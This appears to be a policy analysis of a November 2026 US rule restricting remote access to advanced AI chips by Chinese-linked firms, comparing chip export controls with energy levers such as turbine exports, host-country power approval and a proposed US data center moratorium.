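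A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide computing power above the 12 million threshold to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, or only about 300 Blackwell accelerators, which fill little more than four standard racks.

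The threshold is low compared with earlier policy. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and nobody enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence under its exemption for small orders, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November rule formally repealed that scheme.

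Dividing the chips among several buildings doesn't avoid the threshold if the buildings can share work. Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese developer 300 H100s at each of three sites, and its network lets the sites share work. Each site provides about 4.75 million units, well below the limit, but the three count as *linked data centers* and together provide more than 14 million. If the 900 chips instead serve three unrelated Chinese customers, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule doesn't settle whether their use should be added together.

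The rule also covers a data center that serves a Chinese company indirectly, for example through a Singaporean customer that trains or supplies AI models for the Chinese company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. A landlord or cloud provider may therefore have to ask what its customers do for their own customers.

The most unusual feature of US chip export controls is that they can still apply once the chips are abroad. Suppose a data center in Japan legally imported 2,000 H100s in 2025 for a Japanese bank, and in 2027 wants to rent them to a Chinese AI developer. The chips don't move, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Whoever has the chips must get that licence, even if they had no part in the original export.

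BIS thus gains a continuing legal claim on how foreign owners use their chips. Its main penalty is still to deny them the next generation of chips, so an operator that doesn't plan to buy more American hardware has less to fear.

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to these companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, or "face future export restrictions." Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the deadline at February 17, 2027, and point out that this part of the rule doesn't define "significant." BIS will review applications case by case, but Legal 500 notes that the agency hasn't explained how it will decide them or what happens to an operator whose application is still pending at the deadline.

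The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Johor without this licence. But it would need a licence under the remote-access control if it planned to rent enough of that site to Chinese companies, since that control has no exception for American operators, according to WilmerHale.

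BIS's legal authority is open to dispute. BIS had advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS argues that an older control already covered data centers where a restricted company used more than half of the computing power, and it has invited companies that broke that control to report themselves.

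### Conflicting reports about the rule

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day the Federal Register published it, though early coverage disagreed about the date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that it would take effect in 90 days, but that is the period in which existing providers must get licences. Other dates refer to the BIS press release, dated November 15, and the text's release for public inspection on November 16. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

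The geographical scope caused more serious confusion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) described a restriction on sales to data centers in countries under an arms embargo. The official text covers data centers "wherever located" if the customer or its parent is headquartered in an embargoed country. On Johnson's reading, the rule would not cover a site in Malaysia or Japan, although such sites are the main reason BIS wrote it.

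"Wherever located" doesn't include the United States, however. BIS describes its targets as overseas data centers, and the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover accelerators shipped from California to Virginia.

Lawyers also describe the United Arab Emirates (UAE) differently. Holland & Knight lists the licence requirement for the UAE as new, while Legal 500 presents it as a continuation of the favorable treatment the UAE received in July 2026. Both say a seller must now get a licence unless BIS has already approved everyone who will receive or use the chips. Legal 500 adds that BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of approval.

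### Turbines and reactors as exports

A few governments control exports of the machines that produce electricity, though none controls electricity itself worldwide. Could these governments restrict exports of turbines or reactor parts to gain leverage over AI, as the United States does with chips?

During a trade dispute with China in 2025, the US Commerce Department suspended some companies' licences to supply parts and equipment for Chinese nuclear plants, Reuters reported that June. The reasons were unrelated to AI, but the suspension showed that Washington has the legal means to withhold energy equipment from a rival. It could have had little effect on computing. China has well over 3,000 GW of generating capacity, and its four operating reactors of the American AP1000 design provide about 4.6 GW of that. If the lack of parts had eventually shut down all four, China would have lost less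 than 0.2% of its capacity. It also builds reactors of its own design.

A turbine embargo would matter more to a country that relies on gas and makes no large turbines, such as Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. The supplier would keep some influence after the sale, because parts in the hottest section wear out after roughly three or four years of continuous running. In this respect, a turbine is more like a chip with a service contract than like electricity, which a utility can cut off at once. Russia's experience suggests that this influence works slowly. Siemens Energy and General Electric stopped servicing their turbines there after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Russian operators have kept many of them running.

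Turbines can also reach a forbidden user, despite weighing hundreds of tons, when the importing government wants them to. In 2017, four Siemens turbines sold for a power plant in southern Russia turned up in Crimea, where European sanctions barred such equipment.

A condition about AI would be unworkable in export licences for most turbines because the power goes into a shared grid. It would be a little more workable for on-site generation. If a developer buys 20 turbines to run a single data center, the licence could name the site and restrict what its computers do, and inspectors would know which site to check. But the developer could choose among many makers of small turbines and engines, so the exporting countries would need a much wider agreement than the one that limits exports of EUV machines.

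### Agreements with host countries

An exporter of energy technology can obtain lasting promises from the country that receives it. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement before the United States exports significant nuclear equipment or fuel to a country. In its 2009 agreement, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it then built four reactors that now supply about a quarter of its electricity. Those promises concern weapons material, though, and do not limit who uses the electricity. A country that disliked stricter terms could also ask Russia or China for a reactor.

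Chips are the inducement in the Gulf states' AI agreements. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE agreed to protect American technology from diversion. The UAE provides the land and power, and the United States decides how many accelerators can go there. That November the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. At 2.66 kW each, they would need about 93 MW, less than 2% of the campus's planned capacity, so the UAE could arrange power for far more accelerators than it had permission to buy.

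An agreement of this kind could include energy conditions. For example, the UAE could promise to cut power to any tenant that refused a safety inspection, and the United States could make further chip deliveries depend on that promise. This would give the United States indirect influence over the site's electricity. If the UAE broke the promise, the United States could stop the next shipment, but it could not cut the power itself.

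The bargain weakens as the United States relaxes its chip policy. BIS eased controls for the UAE in July 2026, and a buyer that expects approval has less reason to accept new conditions. The remote-access rule still applies there, even to approved companies, so Washington keeps control over large rentals to Chinese firms.

### When the host restricts its own sites

A host government can restrict a foreign developer on its own. ChinaTalk estimated in April that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad. That computing power needs roughly 1.1 to 1.3 GW from foreign grids, depending on the generation of chips. Three sites in Johor account for nearly all of the overseas capacity traceable to Chinese tenants, so Malaysia's authority over land and power covers a good deal of the computing that Chinese developers rely on.

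Foreign developers are therefore within reach of an energy lever, but usually one that another country controls. The United States couldn't refuse a power connection to a Malaysian site with Chinese tenants, but Malaysia could. It may not want to. Its restrictions so far protect water, electricity supply and the standing of its trade controls, and it earns money from the customers that Washington wants it to turn away.

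The United States can try to change that calculation. When BIS reviews licences for the five added countries, it considers how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review. Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new chip licensing requirements or a lower status in the export control system. In the same month, Malaysia announced its plan to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use. Its minister also had domestic reasons, so American pressure doesn't fully explain the plan.

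This kind of influence depends on what the host stands to lose. Malaysia has 55 operating data centers that will eventually need newer chips, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate. A country with few data centers, or one that could fill them with Chinese accelerators, has less reason to. The host may also enforce just enough to keep its licences, since strict enforcement drives customers away.

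### The gap at home

Borders also limit chip export controls. The controls apply when goods leave the country, or when goods already abroad change hands or are put to a different use. An American developer that buys 100,000 accelerators for a site in Texas exports nothing. If TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, they arrive in Texas as imports, and the United States doesn't require an export licence for shipments to itself.

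The controls may even help American developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows some sales to China only if they don't reduce the supply for American buyers. The exemption for American companies in the five added countries has a similar effect. Nothing in these rules lets a government refuse chips to a developer in San Francisco because it is worried about a dangerous model from that company.

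Congress could fill the gap by requiring a licence for large domestic chip purchases. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a partial precedent. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report very large training runs and computing clusters, but it did not require permission to buy or use chips, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order still shows that the gap comes from how Congress and presidents have designed the controls, since accelerators in Texas are as easy to count as those in Johor.

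Until that changes, the two levers mostly cover different developers:

| Developer and site | Chip lever held by the United States | Energy lever |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Texas | None under export law | Texas and federal authorities |
| Chinese company renting in Virginia | Outside the November rule, as ChinaTalk reads it | Virginia and federal authorities |
| American company building in Johor | Monthly reports, and a licence if it rents enough to Chinese companies | Malaysia |
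| Chinese company renting in Johor | The data center needs a licence above the threshold | Malaysia |
| Chinese company in China with NVIDIA chips | The seller needs a licence | China |
| Chinese company in China with Huawei chips | Only through limits on memory and chipmaking tools | China |

The United States has an energy lever only in Texas and Virginia, where its export controls have little effect. In the other cases, it can combine the two levers only by persuading another government to use its authority over the site.

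### A moratorium with an export clause

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would combine the two levers. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, introduced in March 2026, would halt construction of new AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed laws to protect safety, jobs, electricity customers and the environment. It would also bar exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. The bill hasn't become law.

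The moratorium's sponsors argue that a few very rich companies are changing the economy faster than the public can respond. They point to job losses, higher power bills and the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and they want a pause long enough for elected officials to set terms. A moratorium suits that purpose because companies have to build somewhere. It also gives companies a reason to support safety laws, since construction could resume once those laws pass.

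Opponents reply that construction would move abroad and the United States would lose its advantage to China. This objection is strong without the export clause. Chip factories are sold out, so buyers abroad would quickly take the accelerators intended for new American sites, and American developers could rent them there. The world's total AI computing capacity might hardly change.

The export clause addresses much of the problem of developers moving abroad. A developer could still move, but it couldn't take new American-controlled chips to another country unless that country had similar safeguards. China would have to rely on its own production and on chips it can already access.

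A rough calculation shows how long the American advantage in hardware might last. If China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s and the United States has 16 times as much, as 80,000 Hours estimates, the gap is about 42 million. Suppose the American total stopped growing and China added only Huawei's estimated output for 2026:

42 million ÷ 0.88 million a year ≈ 48 years

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year by 2030, which would close the same gap in two to four years. The United States would therefore lose little of its lead in computing power during a pause of a year or two, but could lose most of it if the pause lasted into the 2030s. The calculation doesn't account for old chips wearing out, which would hurt the country with the larger stock more if it couldn't replace them. China could also gain ground through better algorithms.

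A serious weakness of the clause is that it would cut off allies. Few countries, if any, have laws comparable to the ones the sponsors want, so at first it would stop chip sales to almost everyone. American law would forbid Taiwan to use the accelerators it makes. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would lose access too, although the United States needs their help to keep chipmaking tools and memory from China. These allies might pass similar laws to get chips again, as the sponsors presumably hope, but they might also decide that American technology was too risky to depend on and start designing it out of their products.

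Existing data centers are another difficulty, because their computing power would keep growing if operators could replace old accelerators with new ones during the moratorium. If the moratorium also stopped replacements, NVIDIA would have almost no buyers for its newest chips and would lose the income that pays for designing the next ones. The sponsors might accept that to get a real pause, but it would make the law much harder to pass and keep in force.

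### Energy as a second layer

Another argument for energy controls is *defense in depth*, a principle from security engineering that no single barrier should have to stop every threat. Chip controls sometimes fail, so a check on power or sites might catch what they miss. How much this helps depends on whether the two fail in the same cases. If they fail independently, then:

share that gets past both = share that gets past chip controls × share that gets past energy controls

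Suppose chip controls miss 40% of forbidden projects and energy controls miss 50%. If those misses are independent, 20% of forbidden projects would get past both (0.4 × 0.5). But if every project that gets past the chip controls also evades the energy controls, 40% would still get through.

There are reasons to expect energy controls and chip export controls to be somewhat independent. Different institutions run them, so a president who relaxes export controls to get a trade deal doesn't change a state's rules on grid connections. They also rely on different evidence, so a false statement about a buyer may deceive an export official without changing how much cooling the data center needs.

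Small projects are the main reason for doubt, since a cluster big enough to matter under the November rule would go unnoticed under most grid rules. The second layer is likely to work better against very large sites, but chip sellers and satellites already find those most easily.

Energy and chip controls provide defense in depth only if they cover the same project, and in the United States they mostly don't. An American site faces energy controls but doesn't need an export licence for its chips, while American energy controls don't apply to a site in China, which faces only the American chip controls. Each control may still be worth having on its own. Malaysia comes closest to an overlap, because a data center there needs both a US licence for its chips and local approval for its power.

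The cost of an energy check depends on its timing. If officials review a site while it is under construction, the owner may lose no time. If they start a three-month review of a 1 GW site after the accelerators are in place, the idle hardware costs more than $1.1 billion in depreciation. Routine delays of this kind would drive projects to other countries, where the government that imposed the check has no energy lever.

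The case for a second layer gets stronger if the chip chokepoint weakens. If Huawei eventually makes enough accelerators to export them in large numbers, a data center in Johor could fill its racks without US approval, and the US remote-access rule would lose much of its force there. The site would still need several hundred megawatts from a Malaysian utility, so Malaysia could set conditions on it regardless of where the chips were made.
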